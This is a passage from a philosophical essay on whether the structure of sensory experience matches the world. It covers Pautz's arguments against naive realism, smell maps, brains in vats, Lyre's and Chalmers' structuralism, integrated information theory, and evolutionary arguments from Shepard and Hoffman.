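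The naive realist Bill Brewer answers that we already accept irregular grounding elsewhere. A beautiful painting may have less in common physically with another beautiful painting than with an ugly one. Similarly, a high five and a slap are physically alike but morally very different, an example Pautz credits to Brian Cutter. Pautz replies that beauty and wrongness may depend partly on our emotional responses, and that the irregularity disappears once we include those. He adds that even if some irregular cases are real, a theory with fewer of them is better.

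The appeal to simplicity seems the stronger reply. Everyone needs a rule for how the ear and the brain turn intensity, frequency and critical bands into neural activity. Naive realists also need an equally complicated rule to connect the same physical features with an objective loudness, and the two rules have to agree. If loudness depends on neural activity, the first rule is enough.

Pautz's other argument involves a twin from a species much like ours. The twin's nose responds to molecules as a human nose does, but his brain evolved to process the signals differently. His brain responds to R-limonene more as it does to R-carvone than as it does to citral, so he sorts R-limonene with the mints. Yet his brain states detect exactly the same properties of the molecules as an ordinary human's do, just as mercury and electric thermometers detect the same temperatures through different internal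 states.

A naive realist who explains contact with a smell in terms of what a brain state detects has to say that R-limonene smells the same to the human and the twin. Pautz thinks the evidence suggests that it smells of citrus to the human and of mint to the twin. He adds that if the naive realist were right, similarity in the brain would have nothing to do with similarity in experience. The good fit between them in humans would then be a huge coincidence, as if people with similar names, such as Ned and Fred, always looked alike.

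Brewer denies that the match between smells and brain states would be a coincidence, arguing that if citral and R-limonene really have similar smells, we should expect animals to evolve similar brain states for detecting them. Pautz answers that the similarity of brain states depends on the physical properties of the molecules, the receptors, the wiring behind them and the needs of the species. Brewer could reply that both molecules occur in citrus peel, so an animal that responds to them in similar ways might find more fruit. But then the fruit explains why the brain states are similar, and the supposed objective smells add nothing to the explanation.

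The twin is also a problem for tracking representationalism, because his brain state detects the same properties of R-limonene as the human's. But *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)*, a post on The Brains Blog, points out that the argument works only against theories that rely on how the environment causes a state. A theory that also counts the behaviour a state produces can say that the twin's experience is different, because he sorts the smells differently.

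In *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, Berger makes the related proposal that an experience represents a property by its place among all the experiences that let a creature tell such properties apart. On this view, R-limonene smells different to the twin because it has a different place in his set of smells. We can't use Pautz's example to decide between Berger's view and Pautz's own, because it changes both the twin's brain patterns and how he sorts smells. But the example does count against any theory that appeals only to what the brain detects.

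Craig French and Ian Phillips have modified naive realism to allow for such differences. They say two people can perceive the same property in different ways, partly because their brains work differently. Pautz objects that this has odd consequences. Suppose an orange tomato in normal light and a red tomato in unusual light look exactly the same shade. On French and Phillips's view, what the two experiences are like differs in a way the viewer can't notice, because orange partly constitutes one and red the other.

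Their view also gives up much of the match between experience and the world that naive realism seemed to guarantee. If R-limonene can seem more like mint to one creature and more like citral to another because they perceive in different ways, then contact with the same smells does not determine which of them seem alike.

### Looking for a better physical description

Reflectance curves may be the wrong thing to compare. The eye has only three types of cone, so surfaces with different reflectances can produce the same cone responses and look identical in a given light. Such surfaces are called metamers. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert identify colours with physical properties, but they do not need a separate colour for each curve. According to Berger, they and most others who take this position treat a colour as a type of reflectance, which groups together the reflectances that stimulate the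 cones in the same ratios in normal viewers under standard conditions.

Opponent-process theories of colour vision suggest how to compare these types. The visual system contrasts the response of the L cones with that of the M cones, and the response of the S cones with that of the other two. The table gives invented cone responses for Pautz's three objects.

| Object | L | M | S | L − M | S − (L + M)/2 |
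|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple grapes | 40 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 25 |
| Blue ball | 25 | 30 | 60 | −5 | 32.5 |
| Green leaf | 35 | 45 | 15 | −10 | −25 |

If we treat the last two columns as coordinates, the ball is about 17 units from the grapes and 58 from the leaf. The ball is now physically more similar to the grapes, which matches how it looks. The surfaces are the same, but the new description leaves out differences that the eye can't detect and gives weight to those that the visual system uses.

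Colour experience doesn't fit this simple description exactly. When Brouwer and Heeger simulated cells that make these two comparisons, the results resembled the patterns in V1 rather than the hue circle they found in V4. A defender could adjust the weights to make the distances fit better, and the changes might be small, since Bosten and Franklin argued that models of early colour signals already account well for people's similarity judgments.

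But a description chosen in this way isn't an independent test of a match. We could apply the same method to a twin who sees the ball as more like the leaf, grouping reflectances by their effects on his visual system and weighting the differences as his brain does. We would find that his colour space matches the world as well as ours does. If the method produces a match for every creature, however its brain is wired, finding a match for humans is no evidence that human experience got the world right. This is a milder version of Newman's problem, because the types of reflectance are real properties of surfaces, unlike a relation made up by writing a list. But human vision is still our only reason for choosing these types and distances.

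Byrne and Hilbert could accept this, because their main claim is that colours are physical properties, and a property can be physical even if it interests only creatures like us. The ball would still have its type of reflectance if everyone were blind. But someone who wants to show that the similarities among colours come from the world needs the description to predict something besides the judgments used to choose it, such as how people judge new surfaces. Even success there might show only that we had modelled the visual system well. The evidence would be stronger if the same grouping also mattered for something unrelated to human vision.

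### Maps of smell

Machine learning has made such tests possible for smell. In 2018, as Pautz reports, the olfaction researcher Joel Mainland wrote that no model could predict how a molecule smells from its chemical features. Mainland then helped build one. In 2023, Brian Lee and his colleagues published a "principal odor map", made by training a neural network on about 5,000 molecules and the words people use for their smells. The network converts a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the molecule's position on the map. Molecules that are close together on the map tend to smell alike, even if chemists would not have called them similar.

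The team tested the model on 400 molecules that were not in its training data. Its descriptions were closer to a trained panel's average description than the median panellist's were. So the relation between molecules and smells is regular enough for a network to learn it from a few thousand examples and extend it to new ones. This weakens Pautz's claim that a naive realist would need a "long list" of separate laws, one for each kind of molecule. He also said that he might take objective smells seriously if a simple function linked molecules to smells, but the network's function, though systematic, is far from simple.

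The map does not by itself show that smells match the chemical world. The network learned from human descriptions which molecules to place together. If Pautz's twin and his relatives had supplied the descriptions, a similar network could presumably have learned a map with R-limonene among the mints, and it might have predicted their responses to new molecules just as well. Accurate predictions show that smell depends on molecular structure in a way that a network can learn. Pautz can accept this, since he thinks molecular structure affects smell through the nose and the brain.

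Another study of the map comes closer to an independent test. Wesley Qian and his colleagues, including some of the map's creators, compared it with the chemical reactions that living things use to turn one molecule into another. Molecules close together on the map were more likely to be closely connected by these reactions and to occur in the same natural substance. Chains of reactions tended to follow smooth paths across the map, even where the molecular structure changed abruptly.

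Researchers can find out which reactions occur in a plant without relying on smell. The twin's map would presumably fit those reactions less well, so the comparison could have failed. The result suggests that people's sense of smell groups molecules partly by where they come from, which is close to Helmholtz's idea that sensations preserve the order in which things occur together. If so, two molecules from citrus peel could smell alike because of a real relation between them, although their structures differ.

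The match is only statistical, though, and the researchers did not predict it from a single relation chosen in advance. It also doesn't show that smells are objective in the way naive realists claim. Coming from the same fruit is a relation between molecules and living things, and R-limonene smells of citrus even when it is made in a laboratory.

### A compromise between the world and the brain

Dalbey and Saad have proposed a form of representationalism in which the world and the brain each do part of the work. They begin with the difference between general properties, such as being coloured, and specific versions of them, such as a particular shade of blue. Philosophers call these "determinables" and "determinates". On Dalbey and Saad's theory, a person experiences a specific property F when she is in a brain state of the right kind for experience, and

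1. the state tracks a general property of which F is a specific version; and
2. F is the version whose structure most closely matches the internal structure of the state.

They leave the meaning of "structure" open, but one option they discuss is a position in a space of similarities. A brain state's position depends on how similar it is to other brain states, and a shade's position depends on how similar it is to other shades. If the brain state tracks colour, it makes the person experience the shade whose position corresponds most closely to its own.

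Dalbey and Saad's main example builds on Pautz's twins. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, whereas pure red looks unmixed. Maxwell, an ordinary human, sees an orange chip and experiences a mixed colour. Mabel belongs to a species with different wiring. When she looks at the same chip, her brain goes into the state that Maxwell's brain is in when he sees pure red. She judges the colour to be unmixed and sorts the chip accordingly. By stipulation, her state tracks the same property of the chip as Maxwell's does. A simple tracking theory therefore implies that she experiences a mixed colour, despite how she judges and sorts the chip. Dalbey and Saad's theory implies that she experiences an unmixed one.

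The theory also allows for colours such as olo, because a brain state can track colour in general and pick out a shade that no surface has. It implies that the world limits what people can experience, since a brain state that has never been connected with colour can't produce an experience of a shade. But within those limits, similarities among experiences follow similarities in the brain.

On this theory, people may often misperceive the exact colours of things, because even in ideal conditions nothing makes the brain select the shade a surface has. Dalbey and Saad welcome this consequence, because people with normal vision disagree about which chip is a pure blue and which is slightly greenish, and it is hard to believe they are all correct. They also describe how natural selection could favour a mismatch. If a nutritious fruit and a poisonous one were almost the same greenish blue, animals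 would benefit from brain states that made the two colours seem very different.

Experience is less likely to misrepresent shapes in this way. An animal whose brain responded to round things as if they were triangular would handle them badly, and Dalbey and Saad accept that such a mismatch may be impossible under the laws of nature. On their compromise view, how closely experience matches the world therefore depends on the kind of property. An animal can benefit from exaggerating the difference between two shades as long as it treats each fruit correctly, but it can't pick up the fruit without perceiving its shape roughly correctly.

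The second condition is the difficult one, because a brain state can match the structure of a shade only if the shade has a structure. If colours are types of reflectance, it is unclear what makes orange a mixture of red and yellow apart from the way human brains process colour. If colours are further properties with their own structure, we need to know why that structure goes with those reflectances, which is Pautz's original objection to naive realism. Dalbey and Saad leave both accounts of colour open. Their theory explains how the brain could select one shade from a range, but it assumes that the shades were already ordered before any brain responded to them.

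## Brains in vats and lifelong dreams

The dreamers, amputees and colour-blind people described so far had all lived in the world. Even the woman born without forearms or legs grew up among people with hands, and her ancestors had hands. The world could therefore have shaped the structure of their experience, whatever was in front of them at the time. To find out whether experience needs such a history, philosophers imagine brains without one.

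A vat brain is a living human brain that has never had eyes, skin or muscles and is kept in a tank of nutrients. A computer may send it the signals a body would send, or it may receive no signals and dream its whole life. It has never learned anything from real surroundings. But if it grew from human cells, it has human genes, through which evolution could still have given its experience a structure that matches the world's.

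In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz imagines a mass of nerve tissue that pops into existence and, for five minutes, happens to be in the same state as the brain of someone looking at a tomato on a white background. It has only the parts this experience requires, so it has no eyes and no body. It has no ancestors, it belongs to no species, and the universe around it may be empty. Neither evolution nor anything else in the world has ever shaped it. We can call it a chance brain.

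If a brain formed by chance could have an experience structured like ours, then experience can have its structure without getting it from the world, even if no actual experience does. Nobody can test whether such a brain could have that experience, so the answer depends on which theory of experience is true. Internalists have to say it could, because they think experience depends only on what goes on inside the subject. But internalism alone doesn't explain how a brain gives an experience its structure. Integrated information theory and Lyre's neurophenomenal structuralism both try to explain this.

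### A place in a network

Lyre holds that the specific quality of an experience consists entirely in its relations to other possible experiences. Orange, for example, is whatever lies between red and yellow, opposite turquoise, and so on for every other colour. On this view, a change in one part of this network of relations can affect all the rest. People with red-green colour blindness would therefore experience every colour, including blue and yellow, differently from other people.

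Lyre argues that if colour qualities were intrinsic and unrelated to one another, we could hardly explain why orange looks more like red than like green. This seems too hasty. Two sticks each have their own length, and one can still be longer than the other. Colour qualities could likewise be similar because of their own intrinsic natures.

In the other half of the theory, Lyre claims that neural maps in the brain, such as the one for colour in V4, mirror the network of experiences. Computer models show how such a map could form. When an input arrives, the unit that responds best to it adjusts to fit it more closely, and so do its neighbours. After many inputs, similar colours activate neighbouring units. Different neural arrangements can mirror the same network, so two people can have the same colour experiences without having identical brains.

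Lyre doesn't discuss brains in vats, but he thinks two brains in the same neural state could not possibly differ in experience. That implies that a brain formed by chance would experience the tomato's red, as long as it has the whole colour map. If chance had produced only the activity for red, without the wiring that makes other colours possible, the activity would have no place in a network and so no specific quality.

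A brain in a vat that received no signals might never develop a normal colour map, because these maps organise themselves in response to input. So on Lyre's theory, brains may usually get the structure of their experience through contact with the world (or with a computer that imitates it), without that contact being part of the structure itself.

Lyre does require contact with the world for *representation*. Part of someone's brain might happen to have the same layout as a crater on the moon, but it would not represent the crater if the person had never had any contact with it. The colour map in a brain formed by chance would therefore represent no surfaces. This fits awkwardly with Lyre's statement that the character of an experience is its content as the subject experiences it, since content usually means what a state represents. He eases the tension by treating talk of content as only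 a useful way to describe neural maps.

It is hard to test whether experience consists entirely of relations. Researchers can use brain recordings to predict how an experience will seem, for instance which of two colours it will resemble more. But Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, points out that such tests presume a mapping between neural structures and structures of experience. Successful predictions would support that mapping, but they wouldn't show that experience has no features besides relations.

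### The inverted spectrum

Suppose Ann and Ben agree about which colours are alike, but what Ann experiences when she sees a rose is what Ben experiences when he sees the sky. This is a version of the inverted spectrum. If it is possible, the relations among colour experiences do not determine what each experience is like.

Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, describes a simplified visual experience as a function that assigns three numbers to each point of the visual field. The numbers give the colour's position on a red-green axis, a yellow-blue axis and a brightness axis, each running from −1 to 1. If we list redness first, blueness second and brightness third, (1, 0, 1) is a bright pure red, but if we swap redness and blueness, it is a bright pure blue. Someone who knows the numbers but not what the axes stand for cannot tell whether (1, 0, 1) is red or blue.

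The inverted spectrum is compatible with the claim that the structure of experience matches the structure of the world. Ann's and Ben's colours stand in the same relations, so any relations among surfaces that match hers also match his. The inversion is a problem only for Lyre's further claim that the quality of red consists entirely of its relations.

In the first of his three replies, Lyre points out that human colour space is lopsided. People can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and red can be more saturated than yellow, so swapping the colours would change people's judgments. This is a good argument that no actual human has an inverted spectrum, but other creatures might have a more symmetrical colour space.

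Lyre also argues that colour is tied to the other senses. For example, dark surfaces get hotter in the sun than light ones, and he thinks an inversion would conflict with this. But someone who had always seen dark surfaces as light would have learned that light-looking surfaces get hot. Lyre could answer that this person's experience of those surfaces would then have the same relations to everything else as our experience of black, and so would *be* our experience of black, but this answer assumes the view he is defending.

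Lyre admits that he can't rule out qualities whose identity is independent of all relations, though he regards them as excessive metaphysics. Chalmers thinks there are such qualities. He uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who has always lived in a black-and-white room. She could learn every structural fact about what happens when people see red roses and still not know what seeing one is like. Chalmers notes that a consistent structuralist should deny that Mary is missing any fact. The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already denies that she is, but both sides can accept that colour relations are a proper subject for science.

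### Why space might feel extended

In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) applied integrated information theory to two very small simulated networks. According to the theory, an experience is a structure of causes and effects. Each network had seven light receptors, a middle layer of seven units, and four muscle units that turned an eye towards a bright dot. The networks differed only in the connections within the middle layer. In the "grid" network, weak connections joined each unit to its neighbours, while the units in the "map" network were not connected to each other.

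They also behaved almost identically. Both usually centred the dot within 50 time steps, and their muscles' responses to different inputs had a correlation of 0.97. An observer could work out the dot's position equally well from either middle layer.

Their causal structures were very different. The theory looks for groups of units whose causes and effects within the system cannot be split into independent parts. In the grid, neighbouring units form such groups because they share inputs and outputs. The grid had 79 groups, ranging from single units to the whole row, while the map separated into seven individual units.

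The groups in the grid overlap, join and contain one another as the spots of felt space do. According to Grasso and colleagues, this is why a system built like the grid feels space as extended, while a map feels no space. A network with the same number of units and connections as the grid, but connected at random, lacks this pattern.

The simulation shows that two networks can do the same job with different causal structures. The claim that only one of them could experience space follows from the theory, and the simulation could not test it. Grasso and colleagues do mention some evidence from people. Damage to the back of one side of the cortex, where the wiring is grid-like, can remove part of space from imagination as well as from sight. Damage to visual areas below the cortex, which are wired more like the map, disrupts eye movements but affects visual experience only indirectly. Other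 theories that locate visual experience in the cortex would predict much the same effects.

If the theory is right, a brain in a vat with the usual wiring would experience extended space, and so would a brain formed by chance, for as long as it lasted. The theory identifies experience with a structure that doesn't include the receptors or muscles. The grid has that structure even when all its units are off, so it doesn't need a stimulus.

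The theory also allows that a creature could move its eye normally even if the space it experienced did not match the space around it. Suppose someone shuffled the connections between the receptors and the grid, then rewired the muscles to compensate. The eye would follow a moving dot as well as before. But Grasso and colleagues predict that the dot would seem to jump from place to place at random, because neighbouring points on the retina would no longer activate neighbouring units.

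So the theory needs a separate explanation of why human experience fits the environment so well. William Mayner, Bjørn Juel and Giulio Tononi argue that a stimulus such as a tomato triggers a state in the brain, but the brain's own connections supply the structure of the experience. Those connections can come to fit an environment through evolution, development and learning. The three propose measuring the fit partly by the richness and variety of the structures that typical stimuli from the environment trigger. On this account, a brain that formed by chance could have the same structure as ours, but it would fit an environment only by luck.

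### Why Dretske and Tye say no

Dretske and Tye are tracking representationalists, so they have to deny that a chance brain has any experiences. They hold that a state represents what it detects when the senses are working as they were designed to, in the kind of environment they were designed for. A chance brain has no senses, and nothing designed it. Pautz quotes Tye's statement of the general idea: "phenomenal character is in the world".

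Tracking theorists need not treat all vat brains alike. If evolution determines a brain state's function, then a brain grown from human cells still has states whose function is to detect red or round things, even if those states have never detected any. They could then accept that this brain has experiences, because its evolutionary history links it to the world even though its own life does not.

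The view is hardest to accept when chance produces a whole person. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp and by coincidence turned it into an exact physical replica of him. The replica would walk home and greet his friends. If it burned its hand, it would shout and say that it hurt. Dretske accepted that it would feel nothing, because its states have no history that could give them a function. Many people find that incredible. A tracking theorist can avoid this conclusion by letting the replica's experience depend on what its states detect from then on, since it has working eyes, but this doesn't help with a chance brain that has no eyes.

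One advantage of the view is that it gives a simple account of how people experience shapes. Objects really are round or square, so contact with round things is a natural explanation for the experience of roundness. Pautz replies that the evidence about colours and smells favours explaining experience by the brain, and that the simplest theory would treat shape in the same way. But shape may well be different, since Dalbey and Saad gave a reason to think that misperceiving it is more harmful to animals.

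Tye has also suggested that we can know without any evidence that a chance brain would lack experience. Pautz disagrees, because we can't tell from a physical description alone whether experience is present. The same point counts against anyone who thinks it *obvious* that a chance brain would see a tomato.

### How can a brain experience roundness?

If internalists are right, the chance brain has an experience of something round, although nothing in front of it is round and neither is the activity in its tissue. Pautz thinks this is a serious puzzle for internalists, even though he is one.

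Pautz begins by claiming that the experience of seeing a tomato must be of something round. The words "a round thing is present" could have meant that a triangular thing is present, since people choose what words mean. But it seems impossible for someone to have exactly this experience and for it to be of a triangle. In *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience* (2023), Pautz compares the experience with the Japanese flag. Nobody could say what that flag is without mentioning a round shape, and he thinks the same is true of the experience.

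So the chance brain must be related to roundness in some way, and internalists need to say how. The brain doesn't detect round things. Its state would respond to them if someone connected it to a pair of eyes in the usual way, but with other connections the same state would respond to triangles, or to patterns of bits in a computer. Since the brain belongs to no species, no set of connections is the normal one. The brain's behaviour doesn't relate it to roundness either, because it wouldn't react if someone threw a tomato at it.

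An internalist could offer a list that pairs one brain state with roundness, another with squareness, and so on. Pautz objects that a list of the states actual creatures have would leave out possible creatures with very different brains. He also objects that countless lists agree about humans but disagree about aliens, and nothing makes one of them correct. It would then be indeterminate whether an alien experienced shapes or something quite unlike them.

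Pautz concludes that internalists should accept a basic relation, one they cannot analyse in other terms, between subjects and properties such as roundness. Someone stands in this relation to roundness because they are in a certain brain state, much as an apple is coloured because it is red. He admits that the view looks complicated and arbitrary. Some brain states would relate a subject to such properties and the states of a car engine would not, and there may be no explanation of why a given brain state relates someone to roundness. He hopes that the links between brain states and properties will look more systematic once we know more about the brain.

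Integrated information theory derives sizes and distances in felt space from overlapping groups of units, but this leaves part of the puzzle unsolved. Stretches of time also overlap, join and contain one another, so the pattern of overlaps does not by itself explain why the experience is of a *shape*, a property that a tomato could have. Lyre would say that only contact with the world can add this, which a chance brain has never had.

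David Papineau, another internalist, rejects the claim that starts the puzzle. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), he argues that experiences have a rich internal structure but no essential connection with any property of objects outside the mind. On his view, a certain kind of experience represents roundness because round things regularly cause it in us. The same experience in a brain formed by chance would represent nothing.

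Papineau accepts that this conflicts with common sense, but he thinks common sense is unreliable here. If someone sees an orange to the left of a white box, it seems obvious that one part of her experience is to the left of another. If the box is also further away than the orange, it is much less obvious that one part of her experience is further from her than the other. The moon also looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin that just covers it at arm's length in one position will just cover it in the other.

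These examples count against the idea that parts of an experience literally have shapes and positions. Papineau acknowledges that they are weaker evidence against Pautz's view, which says only that the experience represents such properties. Papineau's main objection to Pautz is that the basic relation explains nothing and is "a kind of magic".

Pautz answers that Papineau can't explain why roundness seems to be part of the experience. Papineau suggests, roughly, that we confuse what causes an experience with what it consists of. But if objects of different shapes regularly gave people different headaches, nobody would think that the shapes were part of the headaches. This is a good reply, but the cases differ in an important way, because a visual experience has many parts whose relations correspond to those among the parts of a scene, while a headache has hardly any. People would therefore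 be less likely to confuse a headache with its cause.

The dispute affects what it would take for a chance brain's experience to match the world. If Pautz is right, the experience is accurate only if something round is present, so in an empty universe it is a hallucination. If Papineau is right, the experience has a structure but is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Pautz's view also raises a question about ordinary people. If brains alone determine which shapes we experience, why do those shapes match the ones objects have? Inheritance might explain the match in our case, but in a brain that formed by chance, it could only be a coincidence.

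### Real objects in a simulated world

David Chalmers avoids the coincidence by denying that objects have the shapes we experience. According to Pautz, Chalmers distinguishes the "perfect" roundness we experience from the "imperfect" roundness of a tomato, which is some complicated physical property quite unlike it. Chalmers thinks relativity and some interpretations of quantum mechanics support this view. People still say something true when they call a tomato round, because the word refers to the property tomatoes have.

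Pautz illustrates the view with a planet where egg-shaped tomatoes give people the experience that round ones give us. One might say that the people there misperceive their tomatoes while we perceive ours correctly. Chalmers would say that no tomato on either planet has perfect roundness, and that "round" refers to a different physical property on each.

In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers says he is most inclined to think spatial words refer to whatever plays certain roles. These roles include causing spatial experiences and the part that space plays in how things move and interact. This idea is the basis of his answer to scepticism, which he first gave in an essay about the film *The Matrix*. He argued that someone who has spent her whole life in a simulation is not massively deceived, because there are tables and trees in her world, and they are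 made of bits.

Suppose a woman is a brain in a vat, and a computer has always supplied her with a simulated street where a bakery stands to the left of a chemist's. The program keeps track of the bakery when she looks away. She can walk from one shop to the other in a few steps, and a ball thrown from one door can hit the other. Something in the computer then plays the role of nearness, even if the data for the two shops are on different disks. When she seems to see the bakery on the left, her experience has a momentary match with the simulated street. It can also have a match between spaces, and an inherited match if she learned about streets from this one.

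This match is more substantial than the nearly trivial one in Raleigh's proposal about the man wired to a machine. Chalmers requires the relation inside the computer to do much of what distance does, and a simulation can fail to do this. Suppose the computer only plays a recording, and by luck the woman always tries to move in ways that fit it. Her experience would be the same, but nothing in the computer would keep track of the bakery while she looked away, and the recording would have played on unchanged if she had turned right instead of left.

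Many people still feel that the woman is badly wrong about her situation. Papineau discusses a version of this objection from Angela Mendelovici. If a vat brain's thoughts are about the computer, then its thought "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, since the program has not put it in a simulated vat. Yet the brain seems mistaken about *something*. Papineau shares the intuition but doubts it shows what Mendelovici thinks it does. Chalmers can say that the woman's experience presents perfect shapes that nothing around her has. But on his view the same is true of us, so this doesn't make her any more mistaken than we are.

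### A chance brain and a chaotic dream

Chalmers' answer does not cover a brain that forms by chance in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing around the brain stores the state of a tomato, or would change that state if the brain could reach for the tomato. Chalmers accepted this limit when he considered the possibility that all our experiences are uncaused and orderly only through an enormous coincidence. He thought there would then be no physical world for us to be right about.

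It isn't clear how to ask whether a chance brain has a match between spaces, because its experiences have no usual causes. We could use the causes that the same experiences have in humans, and then its colour experiences would match the world as well as ours do. But Pautz objects to a similar move on the grounds that the choice of humans is arbitrary. We could equally choose an imaginary species of brains connected to computers, in which bits cause the same experiences.

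A lifelong dream could be more like a simulation. If the dreamed street stayed the same from night to night, and the bakery was still there when the dreamer turned round, some process in her brain would have to keep track of it. That process might play enough of the right roles to count as the bakery in her world. The bakery would then be part of her brain, which is odd, but no odder than a simulated bakery being made of bits.

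Real dreams are much less stable, and we can imagine one that is less stable still. The bakery turns into a ship, the ship turns into a staircase, and no event makes any other more likely. No process keeps track of these things, so there are no objects for the dreamer to be right about. Yet the dreamer's experience could still have structure at each moment. The ship could seem to be to the left of a lighthouse, and its orange sail could look closer in color to the red lamp than to the green sea.

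## Whether evolution favours perception that preserves structure

Natural selection favours experiences that help animals leave offspring, and these need not be accurate. Accuracy can help, though, since animals that saw a cliff edge in the wrong place would have left few descendants. Many people therefore expect human experience to be roughly accurate, whereas a brain that formed by chance could match the world only by luck.

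### Regularities that show when input is missing

Roger Shepard expected evolution to build facts that hold everywhere in the world into the way animals perceive it. In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (2001) uses the body clock as an example. Animals raised without any daily change in light or temperature still keep to a cycle of activity close to 24 hours, so the cycle must be internal. Shepard expected the same of other universal facts, because genes that build in such a fact should spread at the expense of genes that leave each animal to discover it "by trial and possibly fatal error".

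A rule of this kind is hard to detect while the senses supply plenty of information, because perception then follows the scene. Experiments on apparent motion remove that information. An experimenter shows a shape in one position, then an identical shape in another, and keeps alternating them. Nothing moves, but people see a single object moving back and forth. Shepard's explanation is that in our world an object is much more likely to have moved than to have vanished just as a similar one appeared nearby.

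The kind of motion people see depends on the shapes. If two identical flat shapes differ in orientation, people see one shape turning within the plane. If the flat shapes are mirror images, turning one within the plane can't make it match the other, and people see the shape flip over through the third dimension. Similarly, a rigid rotation could turn a solid into its mirror image, such as a left hand into a right hand, but only in a space with four dimensions. Viewers never report seeing a rigid motion between mirror-image solids. Usually one arm of the object seems to swivel separately, as if on a joint.

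The preferred paths are also surprisingly unlike those of real objects. Under Newton's laws, an object's centre of mass moves in a straight line when no forces act on it, but apparent motion tends to follow a curve when the two positions differ in orientation. People also prefer rotations around an object's axes of symmetry, even where its weight would favour another axis. A uniform cube has the same inertia around every axis through its centre, yet a cube that is really turning steadily seems to wobble unless it turns around an axis of symmetry. Shepard concluded that perception had absorbed the geometry of three-dimensional space but not Newtonian mechanics.

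He proposed a similar origin for the three dimensions of colour. Natural light varies in three main ways, and a visual system with three dimensions can correct for that variation, so that a surface keeps its apparent colour as the light changes. On this account, colour experience has three dimensions because of how natural light varies, although surfaces can differ in many more than three ways. We would then have inherited a colour structure that matches the lighting but only partly matches the surfaces.

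### Where the geometry is

The psychologists Michael Kubovy and William Epstein accept that geometry describes apparent motion well, but they deny that this shows the perceiver has internalized the geometry. A planet moves in an ellipse without representing ellipses, and the visual system may likewise only behave as if it knew the geometry of rotations.

This objection doesn't rule out an inherited match. The hiker's compass takes its layout from the directions, but it contains no knowledge of geography. Similarly, evolution could have given people a visual system that favours certain motions without giving them a stored set of rules.

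Kubovy and Epstein raise other, more damaging doubts. The body clock corresponds to an obvious regularity, the alternation of day and night, but it is harder to say which regularity could have led our ancestors to prefer simple rotations. Every real motion of a rigid object obeys the geometry, including the wobble of a badly thrown plate, so the geometry alone doesn't favour simple motions. The motions our ancestors saw also depended on gravity and weight, which have no effect on the preferred paths. And apparent motion is an unusual situation, so a rule that governs it need not govern ordinary seeing, though Kubovy and Epstein acknowledge considerable evidence that the two share mechanisms.

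The Gestalt psychologists, who did most of the early work on apparent motion, had a rival explanation. They thought the brain settles on simple motions for the same sort of reason that a soap bubble settles into a sphere. If so, the structure would come from the physics of brain tissue rather than from the outside world. Shepard answered that natural selection has shaped the brain's circuits but not soap films. That is true, but it doesn't show that selection produced the preference for simple motions.

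The result with mirror-image solids is Shepard's best evidence, because the limit people run into is the number of dimensions in space. It doesn't show whether the limit comes from evolution or learning, since every viewer had spent a lifetime in three dimensions and, as Shepard admitted, nobody can raise an animal in any other number. In either case, experience would match space because space had shaped it, which is more than his evidence about the preferred paths can establish.

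### Perception as a desktop

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. Their interface theory of perception compares experience to a computer desktop. Two files may appear in the same folder although they are stored in different parts of the drive, and people work faster because the screen hides this. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) applies the comparison to everything we perceive, calling space-time "our four-dimensional desktop" and treating physical objects as its icons.

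The theory starts from the fact that more of something is often not better. Prakash and colleagues point out that too much oxygen kills people, as does too little. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reject the theory, but in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* they illustrate it with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose there are five equally common levels of salt, worth 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 to the frog, and the frog can experience water only as red or green.

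If the frog's experience preserves the order of the levels, the red pools must all be less salty than the green ones, or all saltier. Wherever the boundary falls, pools of the better colour are worth 3 on average. A frog that sees the three middle levels as green and both extremes as red does better, because its green pools are worth (3 + 5 + 3)/3, or about 3.7. This frog will leave more offspring, even though its experience gives the wrong impression of the water by making the freshest and saltiest pools look the same.

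Real animals make comparable mistakes. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez describes one of Hoffman's favourite examples, an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles, which are brown and shiny like the females. For most of the beetle's history, males presumably found mates well enough by approaching anything brown and shiny.

### Fitness beats truth

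Prakash, Hoffman and three colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020). The theorem compares two ways of choosing between options. An animal with the "truth" strategy works out which state of the world is most probable, given what its senses tell it, and then acts as if that state were real. An animal with the "fitness-only" strategy never settles on a state. It picks the option with the highest expected payoff,

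Σ P(w | x) f(w),

where x is the sensory evidence, P(w | x) is the probability of state w given that evidence, and f(w) is the payoff in that state. The theorem shows that the fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and that its advantage depends on how many different percepts the animal can have.

Suppose a forager finds a spotted mushroom and a brown one. Of the mushrooms that look like the spotted one, 60 per cent are nourishing, with a value of 5, and 40 per cent are poisonous, with a value of −20. The brown one is certainly edible but has a value of only 1. A forager using the truth strategy treats the spotted mushroom as nourishing, because that is more likely, and eats it. The expected value of eating it is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5, so a forager using the fitness-only strategy chooses the brown mushroom.

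The truth strategy fails here because it ignores the chance of being wrong. A forager that accurately represented both possibilities and their probabilities would also choose the brown mushroom. Natural selection could produce the same choice by giving the forager a simple disgust at spots, without any representation of poison. The theorem shows that acting on a single best guess puts a forager at a disadvantage, but it does not show that disgust is better than an accurate estimate of the risk.

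Whether evolution favours a short cut or an accurate internal model may depend on the task. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) separates tasks for which a short cut is enough from tasks that require an accurate model, and places vision in the second group. This seems plausible for spatial layout. Inherited disgust can keep an animal from eating one kind of mushroom, but an animal running through a wood meets arrangements of trunks and branches that none of its ancestors met, and it can't have a separate inherited reaction to each.

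### Counting payoff functions

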